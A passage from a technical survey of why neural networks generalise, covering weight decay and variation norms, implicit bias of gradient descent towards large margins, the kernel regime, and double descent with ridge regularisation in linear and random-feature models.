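| Linear function | 1/√n | 4 times as much |
| Network with a fixed number of ReLU units | 1/√n | 4 times as much |
| Sum of functions of one projection each | 1/n^(1/4) | 16 times as much |
| Function of two projections | 1/n^(1/5) | 32 times as much |
| Function of 100 inputs with no further structure | 1/n^(1/103) | about 10³¹ times as much |

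The last column leaves out logarithmic factors, and the last three rows assume only that the functions have bounded slopes. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning an unstructured function with weight decay must be this slow. They do show that limiting the variation norm is enough for good generalisation only when the target has suitable structure. A network whose hidden units stay fixed at random values does not benefit from such structure in the same way, because its norm penalises the squares of the outgoing weights. That norm is in general infinite even for a single ReLU unit.

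### Does gradient descent reach the minimum?

The equivalence with the ideal network holds at the global minimum of the penalised objective. Gradient descent may not reach that minimum, because it stops wherever the slope is zero, and some runs in Pilanci and Ergen's experiments ended at worse solutions.

A simple test separates the global minimum from other stopping points. Add a new hidden unit with incoming weights u of length 1 and a tiny outgoing weight ε. The penalty rises by λε. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss falls by about ε times

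|Σᵢ rᵢ · max(0, ⟨u, xᵢ⟩)|,

where rᵢ is the remaining error on training sample i. If this correlation exceeds λ for some u, the new unit improves the objective. If training has stopped and no u exceeds λ, the network is at the global minimum, because the problem is convex when all possible units are available. Training itself checks only the directions in which the network already has units. Bach proves that searching all directions is NP-hard for ReLU units, and so is finding the best direction to within a constant factor. He leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve the same error bounds by another route.

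Extra width helps here because it puts units in more directions. In *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, Bach and Chizat (2021) study the limit of infinitely many units and infinitely small steps. If the initial units cover every direction and training converges, it converges to a global minimum. At any other stopping point, some direction would still improve the objective, and units near that direction would grow exponentially, so training would not stop there. The same analysis covers weight decay, because doubling all of a unit's weights multiplies both its output and its penalty by four.

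The theorem does not establish whether training converges, how long it takes or how many units a real network needs. For ReLU units, it also requires stronger assumptions about the data and the initial weights. Bach and Chizat illustrated the theorem by training networks on data generated by a small ReLU network. With two-dimensional inputs and 4 generating units, a network with 5 units could miss the solution, while networks with 20, 100 and 1,000 units found it. With 100-dimensional inputs and 10 generating units, the share of successful runs quickly approached 100% as the trained network grew beyond 10 units. These experiments show that width makes the minimum easier to find, but they do not test generalisation from a fixed training set, because each training step used fresh data.

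*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) proves that, at finite width, gradient descent with weight decay enters a region close to the global minima of the unpenalised training loss. The theorem covers many architectures but requires very smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that one layer has more weights than there are numbers in the training labels, and that the gradient does not drive the weights to infinity. A wide network has many exact fits with very different norms, so getting close to one does not show that the variation norm is small.

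Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, asked whether training leads to the sparse solutions that the theory describes. They point out that the existence of such solutions does not show whether gradient-based learning finds them. In their main experiment, they trained a network with 200 hidden units on four samples with one-dimensional inputs, labelled by a function with two ReLU units. They used large initial weights, which put early training in the kernel regime, where the network fits the data while its hidden units barely change direction.

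The training loss reached its lowest point after 447 passes through the data, while the units still pointed in many directions. Over the next 15,000 or so passes, weight decay shrank the units and left small errors on the training samples. These errors pulled the units towards a few directions, and the pull became stronger as the units shrank. By 80,000 passes the units had merged into tight groups, and the learned function closely matched the true one. Test error fell long after the network had fitted the training data. Units that point in the same direction act as one, so the 200 units were now equivalent to a much narrower network.

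Xu and colleagues show that, when training takes infinitely small steps, the difference vₕ² − ‖uₕ‖² for every unit shrinks exactly in proportion to exp(−2λt), where t is the training time. Gradient descent with weight decay therefore converges to the balance between incoming and outgoing weights that the equivalence requires. Without weight decay (λ = 0), any initial imbalance stays the same throughout training.

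The proof that units merge also assumes that the units are already balanced, that the pattern of active inputs stays fixed, and that the attracting directions move slowly. At any moment there are at most 4n candidate directions, regardless of the width. The proof does not show that the final directions are those of the global minimum, and in further experiments the units merged into more directions than the true function has. For ReLU networks of finite width, the link between weight decay and the smallest variation norm is therefore proved only for the minimum, and the evidence that training reaches that minimum comes from small experiments.

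## Training with and without a penalty when few inputs matter

A small variation norm should help most when only a few inputs matter and the network must learn which ones. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) constructed such a classification problem in *Regularization Matters*. A network with weak weight decay can learn it from far fewer samples than a network in the kernel regime, where training barely moves the weights. The comparison is also relevant to training without a penalty, where gradient descent can reach either kind of solution.

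### Two informative inputs and d − 2 random ones

Each input is a list of d numbers. The first two determine the label, and four cases are equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |

The other d − 2 numbers are random signs that carry no information about the label. No linear function separates the classes, because x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 have the same label. Four hidden units are enough:

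f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

This is |x₁| − |x₂|, which equals the label. Each unit has incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 or −1, so the variation norm is at most 4 however many random inputs there are.

Every input has length √(d − 1). With this length and a norm of 4, the width-free bound from the previous section gives an expected test error of at most 16√((d − 1)/n). Wei and colleagues proved the same rate, √(d/n), for any network that has at least four hidden units and minimises the logistic loss plus a sufficiently weak penalty on the squared weights.

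### Why fixed features need about d² samples

A network in the kernel regime acts as a linear model on fixed random features, and its prediction has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are in terms of those features. Training can choose only the coefficients βᵢ. Wei and colleagues proved that with fewer than about d² samples, every choice of coefficients leaves a test error above some fixed constant. This holds even with infinitely many hidden units, and it covers networks in which training adjusts only the outgoing weights.

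The proof compares four test inputs, one for each row of the table, that share the same random part z. A correct classifier gives positive scores to the first two and negative scores to the last two, so the sums of the two pairs of scores must have opposite signs. In a kernel predictor, each sum is a shared term that depends only on z, plus a correction of order at most S/d, where S = Σᵢ|βᵢ|. The correction is small because K gives no special weight to x₁ or x₂ and the contributions of x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 largely cancel. The shared term is typically of order at least S/√n. If n is below a certain multiple of d², the shared term is often larger than the correction. Both sums then have the same sign, and at least one of the four predictions is wrong.

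With d² samples, the error of the penalised network is therefore of order 1/√d, while the kernel predictor's error does not shrink. This comparison covers only growth rates, and the constants are large. The bound of 16√((d − 1)/n) guarantees an error of 10% only with about 25,600 samples per input dimension, so d² samples are enough for that guarantee only when d exceeds about 25,600.

The advantage also appeared in much smaller experiments. Wei and colleagues generated data from a random network with 6 hidden units and 20 inputs, then trained networks with as many hidden units as samples and a very weak penalty. As the number of samples grew, the test error of these networks, averaged over 100 runs per setting, was clearly lower than that of a kernel method with ReLU features in both classification and regression.

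### Weak penalties, large margins and width

The theorem relies on a link between weak penalties and large margins. For a network with one hidden layer, the normalised margin is the margin divided by the sum of squared weights. The four-unit network above has a margin of 1 and a sum of squared weights of 8, so its normalised margin γ is 1/8.

If the squared weights sum to s and the normalised margin is γ, the logistic loss is roughly exp(−γs) once the network fits the data, and the penalty adds λs. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the lowest total over all s is about 0.00010 when γ = 1/8 and about 0.00019 when γ = 1/16. Halving the margin nearly doubles the objective, so minimising it favours a large margin. Wei and colleagues proved that the normalised margin of the minimiser tends to the largest possible value as λ tends to zero. For a suitably small λ, any solution whose objective is at most twice the minimum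 still has at least one-twentieth of the best margin.

The best possible margin cannot fall as the network widens. A wider network can copy a narrower one and set the weights of its extra units to zero, which changes neither the scores nor the sum of squared weights. The margin-based error bound therefore cannot get worse with width. The best margin stops growing once the network has n + 1 hidden units, for the same reason that n + 1 units were enough to minimise the penalised objective. In linear models, by contrast, extra input features increase the norm of the inputs, which can weaken the error bound.

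To test the prediction, Wei and colleagues trained networks of increasing width with a weak penalty. One series used synthetic data generated by a network with 10 hidden units and 20 inputs. The trained networks had 16 to 1,024 hidden units, with 20 runs at each width. The averages included only runs that reached zero training error, which every run did from 128 units upwards. The other series used MNIST, with widths from 64 to 32,768 units and a single run at each. In both series, the normalised margin rose with width and the test error fell, although the MNIST results were noisier. The paper shows these results only as curves. They agree with the theory, but the experiments measured the margin that training reached, while the theorem concerns the best possible margin.

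Whether training can reach the penalised minimum is a separate problem. For infinitely wide networks, Wei and colleagues proved that a modified gradient descent gets close to this minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the dimension and the required accuracy. The modified method in effect restarts a tiny fraction of the hidden units in random directions at every step. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

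### Gradient descent on logistic loss without a penalty

The logistic loss on one sample is log(1 + exp(−u)), where u is the score, signed so that it is positive when the prediction is correct. This loss keeps falling as u grows, so without a penalty the weights keep growing after every training label is correct, and only their direction affects the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear models, this direction converges to the one with the largest margin if some linear function separates the classes.

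This happens because a sample with a large score u pulls on the weights with a strength close to exp(−u), along its input and with the sign of its label. If two samples have scores of 1 and 2 when the weights have length 1, their scores are 10 and 20 at length 10, and the first sample pulls about 22,000 times as hard as the second. As the weights grow, almost all further movement therefore comes from the samples with the lowest scores. The initial weights become negligible beside the accumulated movement, so the final direction is a combination of those lowest-scoring inputs with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin direction.

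The weights grow like log t after t steps, and the training loss falls like 1/t. The gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

The starting point has no effect on the final direction, but at this rate its influence can take a very large number of steps to fade. In the earlier example, gradient descent with squared loss took the weights from (10, 0) to (6, −4). With logistic loss on a single sample (1, 1) with label +1, and the same starting point, the difference of 10 between the weights still never changes, but their sum grows without limit, so their direction tends to that of (1, 1). Gradient descent with a step size of 1 needs about 10⁴³ steps to reach (55, 45).

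Soudry and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without a penalty:

| Passes through the data | Norm of last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
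| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm kept growing slowly, as the linear theory predicts. The validation loss more than doubled even though the network made fewer mistakes, because larger weights raise the probability it assigns to the wrong answers that remain. Validation error fell mostly while the network was still correcting training errors. The last 3,600 passes lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points, so any late growth in the margin had little practical effect here.

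The result also depends on the optimiser. In small two-dimensional experiments, Soudry and colleagues found that momentum and random batches did not change the final direction, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, led to a different one.

Lyu and Li extended the analysis to networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the power is 2. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, summarises the result for training with infinitely small steps. If the loss becomes small enough, it goes on to zero, and the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

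minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training sample,

where θ is the list of all the weights. For one hidden layer, the global minimum of this problem is the function with the smallest variation norm that achieves a margin of 1. A weak penalty selects the same function.

A stationary point need not be that minimum, and Vardi notes that it need not even be a local minimum. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent tends towards large margins, but not that it reaches the largest. It also does not cover networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, because they are not homogeneous.

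### The limit of infinite width

A stronger conclusion holds with infinitely many hidden units. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, study this limit for training with infinitely small steps, a logistic or similar loss and no penalty. Their Theorem 3 states that if training converges in direction, the resulting classifier has the largest margin of all functions with variation norm at most 1. This is the global maximum, even though the training problem is not convex in the weights. Training without a penalty then gives the same classifier as training with an infinitesimal amount of weight decay.

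The theorem has four main conditions:

- The initial units must cover every direction. If they all start with the same weights, they receive the same updates and the network never has more than one distinct unit.
- The distribution of the units' directions, weighted by their size, must converge, and so must the relative pull of the training samples. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave its proof open.
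- The inputs must be such that the network can fit any labels. For ReLU networks, it is enough that no two inputs coincide.
- The activation function must be smooth. A squared ReLU qualifies, but the version for ordinary ReLU units needs a further assumption that Chizat and Bach themselves consider too strong.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence and no sufficient number of hidden units. A rate is known for a simpler procedure that fixes the units' directions and trains only their sizes. With suitable step sizes, the gap to the best margin those directions allow shrinks like (log t)/√t, and the bound on this gap grows only logarithmically with the number of units. This task is much easier, however, because the network doesn't have to find useful directions.

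Chizat and Bach tested the theory with 1,000 ReLU units. The first two inputs lay in one of nine discs of radius 1/8, arranged in a three-by-three grid with neighbouring discs at least 1/8 apart. Each disc had a randomly chosen label. All other inputs were random numbers between −1/2 and 1/2. In one experiment they kept 15 inputs and varied the number of training samples. In another they varied the number of inputs and kept 256 samples, which gave about four hidden units per sample. Over 20 runs, training both layers gave lower test error than training only the outgoing weights. As with the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the paper reports the errors only as curves.

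Their error bound suggests why. Its main term is proportional to 1/√n times a power of R/Δ, where R is the largest input length and Δ is the distance between the classes. When two directions separate the classes, the exponent is about 2.5 for the classifier with the largest margin under the variation norm, regardless of the number of inputs. For the classifier obtained by training only the outgoing weights, the exponent grows with the number of inputs and is about 9 for 15 inputs. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that training only the outgoing weights must do worse, but Wei and colleagues prove this for their particular problem with a lower bound.

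### Which norm gradient descent controls

The two training procedures favour different norms because they change how a unit's contribution grows. If the incoming weights are fixed, the gradient for a unit's outgoing weight does not depend on that weight's current size, so a unit that is consistently twice as useful as another grows twice as much. When both layers train, the larger either of a unit's weights is, the faster the other grows, so a balanced unit's contribution grows exponentially. By the time the less useful unit has grown tenfold, the other has grown a hundredfold. A few useful directions come to dominate, as they do in functions with a small variation norm. Training only the outgoing weights favours spreading a function over many units, because it limits the sum of the squares of those weights.

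Training both layers does not ensure the first outcome, because the scale of the initial weights also matters. If a unit's incoming weight vector has length 100, a change of length 1 turns it by less than one degree. A wide network can fit the data through many such changes, so it stays in the kernel regime. If the initial length is 0.1, the same change can turn the vector in almost any direction.

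Vardi describes a simple model in which this switch between norms is exact. Each coefficient of a linear predictor has the form wⱼ = pⱼ² − qⱼ², and all the pⱼ and qⱼ start at the same value α, so the predictor starts at zero for every α. Suppose the model is trained with squared loss to satisfy a single equation, 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. For α close to zero, gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, (1, 0), which uses only the first input. For very large α, it approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (0.8, 0.4), which uses both inputs.

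With logistic loss, the scale of the initial weights has no effect in the limit of infinite training, but it can determine the result at any realistic stopping time. Chizat and Bach illustrated this by drawing the initial weights of a ReLU network with two inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation 40. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for a kernel, then left it and approached the maximum-margin solution for the variation norm as training continued.

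Weight decay can also move a network out of the kernel regime. In an experiment with 20 inputs and 200 training samples, Wei and colleagues drew every initial weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and trained for 20,000 steps. The networks fitted the training labels within 50 steps. Without a penalty, few hidden units changed which samples activated them, which is typical of the kernel regime. With a penalty of λ = 0.0005 and the same starting weights, many more did, and both the margin and the test accuracy were higher over 20 runs. The explicit penalty made a clear difference to these networks, which started with large weights, whereas in the 2014 width experiments it had reduced test error only slightly.

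### Objections from squared loss

The results on margins do not apply to squared loss, where training can stop at finite weights. Razin and Cohen's matrix completion result, in which every norm can grow without limit, is for squared loss. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) states this result for products of two or more matrices, arbitrarily small initial weights, and quasi-norms as well as norms. It concludes that rank may be more useful than norms for describing what training minimises.

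Norms also grow without limit under logistic loss, but the scores grow with them, so the norm relative to the margin can stay small. In matrix completion the known entries are fixed, so rescaling cannot remove the growth. The matrix completion result is therefore a counterexample to the idea that training always minimises some norm, but it does not contradict the theorems on classification. Soudry and colleagues report that follow-up work on matrix factorisation with exponential loss relates the direction of gradient descent to the largest margin under the trace norm, whatever the starting point, provided that certain quantities converge. Training does not always minimise rank either. According to Vardi, training with squared loss does not minimise the rank of the weight matrices in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, at least on small datasets.

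Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved a negative result for a single ReLU unit. If training from zero always reaches a solution that minimises some function of the weights, that function must have the same value for all non-zero weights, so it cannot distinguish one solution from another. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) notes that the result also holds for a network with one hidden ReLU unit.

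Vardi and Shamir partly answer this objection in the same paper. For a single ReLU unit, training reaches a solution whose Euclidean norm is at most twice the smallest possible for an exact fit. Generalisation bounds require only a small norm, so an approximate preference for small norms can be enough. If a bound has the form B/√n, where B is the norm and n is the number of samples, doubling the norm doubles the bound, and four times as much data would offset this. No comparable factor is known in general for ReLU networks with many hidden units. Vardi does cite one exact result for such networks. When the training inputs are perpendicular to one another and the initial weights satisfy certain assumptions, training with squared loss reaches the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

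### Randomly chosen networks that fit the data

Another objection is that gradient descent may not be the reason networks that fit the data often generalise. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several optimisers that do not use gradients. With small training sets, where such methods are most practical, they found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They conclude that implicit regularisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. Kim and colleagues' learning-rate experiment suggests that this conclusion does not extend to every setting, since changing only the step size made the test loss much worse.

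The simplest alternative to gradient descent is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits every training label. Such a network can generalise without relying on gradients or norms, because a function with test error above ε fits n random samples with probability at most exp(−εn). If a random draw gives the true function with probability p, the expected share of such functions among the draws that fit the data is at most exp(−εn)/p. This share is small once n is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/ε.

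The probability p can be much larger than one would expect from the number of weights. Suppose each weight takes one of 16 values, including 0, 1 and −1, and consider the problem of Wei and colleagues with 100 inputs. A network with 1,000 hidden units has 101,000 weights. It computes the true function if four units have the right 404 weights and the other 996 have outgoing weights of zero, which makes their incoming weights irrelevant. This fixes only 1,400 weights. For ε = 0.1, about 38,900 samples then bring the share of bad functions below one in 1,000, compared with about 2.8 million if all 101,000 weights had to be fixed. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), by Buzaglo and colleagues, develops this kind of argument and concludes that typical networks that fit the data generalise when a narrow network generated the labels.

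In this simple count, though, each additional hidden unit still adds about 28 samples to the requirement, so the count gives no useful guarantee for a network with more hidden units than samples. The count might be too pessimistic, but *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that extra width does make guess-and-check worse in matrix factorisation, with both linear and non-linear activations. It also shows that guess-and-check is inferior to gradient descent in that setting.

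The earlier 2 × 2 matrix, with three known entries equal to 1, shows how width can have this effect. With one hidden unit, the fourth entry has to be 1. With very many units and independent random weights scaled to keep the entries at a fixed size, the four entries of the product become almost independent. Matching three then gives almost no information about the fourth, which is as likely to be negative as positive. Gradient descent from a tiny starting point still gives a value close to 1, because it builds up the strongest component first. In the same theory, adding layers has the opposite effect and improves the results of guess-and-check.

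## Least squares at and beyond the interpolation threshold

Squared loss complicates the theory of implicit regularisation for ReLU networks and matrix factorisation, but it gives an exact result for linear models. Gradient descent from zero reaches the minimum-norm interpolator, here the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, as in the earlier example of two weights that must sum to 2. The test error of this solution has a simple formula. The error can rise to a very high peak near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which exact fitting first becomes possible, but an explicit penalty can remove the peak.

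### Where gradient descent from zero ends

Least squares finds coefficients β that minimise the sum of (yᵢ − ⟨β, xᵢ⟩)² over the training samples. Each sample contributes a multiple of its input xᵢ to the gradient, so if gradient descent starts from β = 0, β is always a linear combination of the training inputs.

For a single sample with input (1, 2) and label 5, gradient descent can start at β = (0, 0) and add 0.1 times the current error times the input at each step. The first step gives β = (0.5, 1), which predicts 2.5, and the second gives (0.75, 1.5), which predicts 3.75. Each step halves the remaining error, so β converges to (1, 2), which has length 2.24. Every other exact fit equals (1, 2) plus a nonzero multiple of (2, −1). These two vectors are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem every other exact fit is longer. For example, (3, 1) has length 3.16 and (5, 0) has length 5.

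*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the general proof that gradient descent, started from zero with any sufficiently small step size, reaches the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly. Any two exact fits make the same predictions on the training inputs, so their difference is perpendicular to every training input. The gradient descent solution is a combination of the training inputs, so it is perpendicular to its difference from any other exact fit, which makes it the shortest. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖β‖² to the sum of squared errors, approaches the same solution as λ tends to zero.

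### The peak when samples equal coefficients

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with d = 500 inputs, each with one coefficient. The inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so the data are isotropic (they vary equally in all directions). The true coefficient vector has length 1, and the labels contain noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5. The excess error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the noise-free label. A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 1.

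Without a penalty, the average excess error is

(1 − n/d)·‖β‖² + σ²·n/(d − n − 1) when n < d − 1, and

σ²·d/(n − d − 1) when n > d + 1,

where β now stands for the true coefficients. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the versions for large d, which leave out the −1. The first term is lost signal. The training inputs span only n of the d directions, and the minimum-norm solution is zero in all the others. The remaining terms come from fitting the noise.

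| Training samples n | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 2.40 | 0.43 |
| 500 | infinite | 0.39 |
| 550 | 2.55 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without a penalty, increasing the sample size from 250 to 450 more than triples the error. Between 375 and 625 samples, the fitted model is worse than always predicting zero, and the error only returns to its 250-sample level at about 668 samples.

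Suppose the model already fits n samples and a new one arrives. Fitting it exactly while still fitting the others means moving β along the part of the new input that is orthogonal to the old inputs. The distance moved is the error on the new sample divided by the length of that part. With 250 earlier samples the length is about 16, so fitting a noisy label hardly changes β. With 499 earlier samples only one free direction remains, and the new input's component in that direction is a normally distributed number, often well below 1. A little label noise can then move β far from its true value.

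The singular values of the data matrix, which has one training input per row, measure how strongly the training inputs vary in each direction they span. In a direction with singular value s, noise of variance σ² adds σ²/s² to the error. The smallest s² is about 43 at n = 250 and 1.3 at n = 450. At n = 500 it is usually below 0.002, so that direction alone adds more than 125 to the error.

The norm of the learned coefficients also rises towards the peak. A formula from Hastie and colleagues gives a squared norm of about 0.75 at n = 250 and 3.2 at n = 450, whereas the true coefficients have a squared norm of 1. Gradient descent still finds the coefficients with the smallest norm that fit the labels, but near the threshold even that norm is large, because there are few ways to fit the noise.

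### How a ridge penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate in each direction by s²/(s² + λ). This barely changes directions in which the data vary strongly and almost eliminates the others. Nakkiran and colleagues show that each direction then contributes on average

(‖β‖²λ²/d + σ²s²)/(s² + λ)²

to the excess error. In a direction with s² = 1, a penalty of λ = 125 reduces the contribution from 0.25 to 0.002. In a direction with s² = 500, the contribution is tiny either way and falls from 0.0005 to 0.0004.

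Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = dσ²/‖β‖², which is 125 here. The singular value s cancels, so the same penalty is best in every direction and for every number of samples. For large d and a true coefficient vector of length 1, the total excess error with this penalty is

½[√(b² + 4σ²) − b], where b = n/d − 1 + σ²,

which is a rearrangement of a formula of Hastie and colleagues. It falls steadily as n grows, with no peak at n = d.

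In practice σ and ‖β‖ are unknown, so one can instead choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each sample on a model trained on all the others. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic data and in the limit of large n and d, this gives the same error as the best λ.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a penalty, because it learns slowly in directions with small singular values. At n = 500 the largest s² is about 2,000, which allows a step size of 1/2,000. After 16 steps, gradient descent has covered 0.8% of the distance to the least-squares solution in a direction with s² = 1, the same share as ridge regression with λ = 125. In a direction with s² = 500 it has covered 99%, compared with 80% for ridge regression. Covering 99% of the distance in the weaker direction would take about 9,200 steps. Most of the harm from noise comes from such weak directions,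 so stopping early adds to the regularisation from the starting point by limiting how much of the noise gradient descent fits.

### More coefficients with the same data

The table varies the number of samples, whereas the puzzle of overparametrisation concerns the size of the model. Suppose there are always 250 samples, and the true coefficients keep a total length of 1 but are spread over more and more inputs. The same formulas then give:

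| Coefficients d | Excess error, no penalty | Squared length of learned coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

The error falls after its peak at d = 250, but only to 0.75, and then rises towards 1. Hastie and colleagues point out that the minimum-norm solution approaches predicting zero in this model. As d grows, the 250 training inputs span a smaller share of the directions, so the solution captures a smaller share of the signal. If the noise variance is at least as large as the signal, the error beyond the threshold never falls below that of predicting zero.

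The norm shrinks as the model grows, so a smaller norm alone does not show that a larger model predicts better. The norm-based error bounds hardly improve either, because the length of the inputs grows as about √d. The product of the norm and this length falls only from about 19 at d = 500 to about 18 at d = 5,000.

Larger models do better when the additional inputs carry information that the smaller model lacks. In another model from Hastie and colleagues, the label depends on many independent features, but the regression uses only the first d of them. The missing features act as additional noise, which decreases as d grows. If the signal is five times as strong as the noise and the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + d/n), where n is the number of samples, every model below the threshold is worse than predicting zero. The lowest error occurs in the second descent, at slightly more than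 five features per sample, and is still about 92% of the error from predicting zero.

The gain is larger when the features overlap. Hastie and colleagues also study data in which 20 hidden factors determine the label, and each feature is a noisy measurement of those factors. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, so the error keeps falling beyond the threshold. With many features, the best ridge penalty tends to zero even when the labels are noisy, because the measurement noise in the features already acts like a penalty. Fitting noise can also be harmless in data like these, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

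### Hidden units with random incoming weights

Adding coefficients to a linear model means adding inputs, but a hidden layer can be widened without changing the data. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2019) studies networks with H hidden units whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the H outgoing weights, by ridge regression, so the interpolation threshold is at H = n. The paper's formulas for the test error are exact in the limit where H, n and d grow in proportion.

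Without a penalty, the error is infinite at H = n even if the labels contain no noise, because a limited number of random units cannot represent the target perfectly and the part they miss acts like noise. Beyond the threshold, the errors from lost signal and from fitted noise both fall as H grows. The predictions do not drift towards zero, because every new unit is another function of the same d inputs.

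Very wide networks of this kind have a built-in penalty. Each unit's output is the sum of a constant, a linear function of the inputs, and a remainder. Ridge regression adds λ to each diagonal entry of a matrix of similarities between training samples. In a very wide layer, the remainders also add nearly the same amount to each diagonal entry and little elsewhere. For ReLU units, the effect is the same as ridge regression on the original inputs with a penalty of about 0.36d, or 182 for d = 500.

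In the earlier linear example, with n = d and the same signal and noise, linear regression without a penalty has an infinite average error, and the best ridge penalty reduces it to 0.39. Mei and Montanari's formula gives an error of about 0.40 for a very wide random ReLU layer with no explicit penalty.

An explicit penalty adds to the built-in one, so in a very wide network it helps only if the best penalty for the linear problem, dσ²/‖β‖², exceeds the built-in 0.36d. For ReLU units, this means a signal-to-noise ratio, ‖β‖²/σ², below about 2.75. Above that value, Mei and Montanari find that very wide networks with a vanishing penalty have the lowest error over all widths and penalties. The ratio in the linear example is 4, so an extra penalty would increase the error.

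The second descent does not always go below the first. With n = d and no penalty, a very wide network has a higher error than predicting zero once the noise variance exceeds about 1.6 times the signal. A network with very few units does better because its predictions are close to zero. In Mei and Montanari's calculations, using the best penalty at each width removes the peak, and the error falls steadily as units are added.

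The theory lets the sizes grow before the penalty vanishes, so it does not prove the result for exact interpolation, where Mei and Montanari conjecture that the error is the same. When n and H are proportional to d, the networks also learn only the linear part of the target, and the non-linear part acts like label noise. In simulations with 300 samples and 100 inputs, a noise-free target with a non-linear part gave almost the same results as a linear target with label noise of equal variance. The model therefore explains why extra hidden units need not harm generalisation, but not how trained hidden units find useful features.

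### Does a tuned penalty always prevent the rise?

The formulas so far mostly describe the limit of large samples and models. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for isotropic Gaussian inputs and the best ridge penalty, an additional sample never increases the expected test error. This holds at every sample size, whatever the true coefficients, the noise level and the number of inputs.

The proof writes the error as a sum of contributions from each direction. At the best penalty, a direction with singular value s contributes σ²/(s² + λ), which falls as s grows. Adding a row to the data matrix cannot reduce any of its singular values, counting directions the samples do not yet span as zeros, so no term in the sum increases. The error also does not rise with more data at any fixed penalty larger than the best one, so choosing too large a λ does not bring back the peak.

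In a second theorem, the full input has p numbers, and a model of size d uses only its projection onto d random directions. With the best penalty for each size, the expected error never rises as d grows towards p. This result depends on the random projection, which makes each additional direction as informative on average as the previous ones. It can fail when later features carry less signal. In one example from Hastie and colleagues, the share of the signal that the model does not capture falls like 1/(1 + d/n)², and the error of tuned ridge regression is lowest near d = n and rises in larger models.

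Tuned ridge regression can also get worse with more data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs:

| Probability | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2% | (0, 1) | 20 or −20, equally likely |

The best linear predictor has coefficients (1, 0). With one training sample, the best penalty is about 0.17 and the expected test error is below 8.157. With two, the best penalty is about 0.64 and the expected test error is above 8.179. Unavoidable noise accounts for 8 of each error, so the excess rises from below 0.157 to above 0.179.

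The first coefficient needs only a weak penalty because its labels are exact, while the second needs a very strong one because its labels are pure noise. A second sample raises the chance that the noisy input appears in the training data from 2% to about 4%, so the best single penalty becomes stronger and the first coefficient less accurate. This conflict does not arise under the theorem's assumptions, because the noise is the same for all inputs and a single λ is best in every direction.

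For Gaussian inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the error never rises with more data if the penalty is adapted to the covariance of the inputs. They conjectured in 2020 that the ordinary ridge penalty also guarantees this, and checked a sufficient condition numerically in a range of cases.

### From linear models to trained networks

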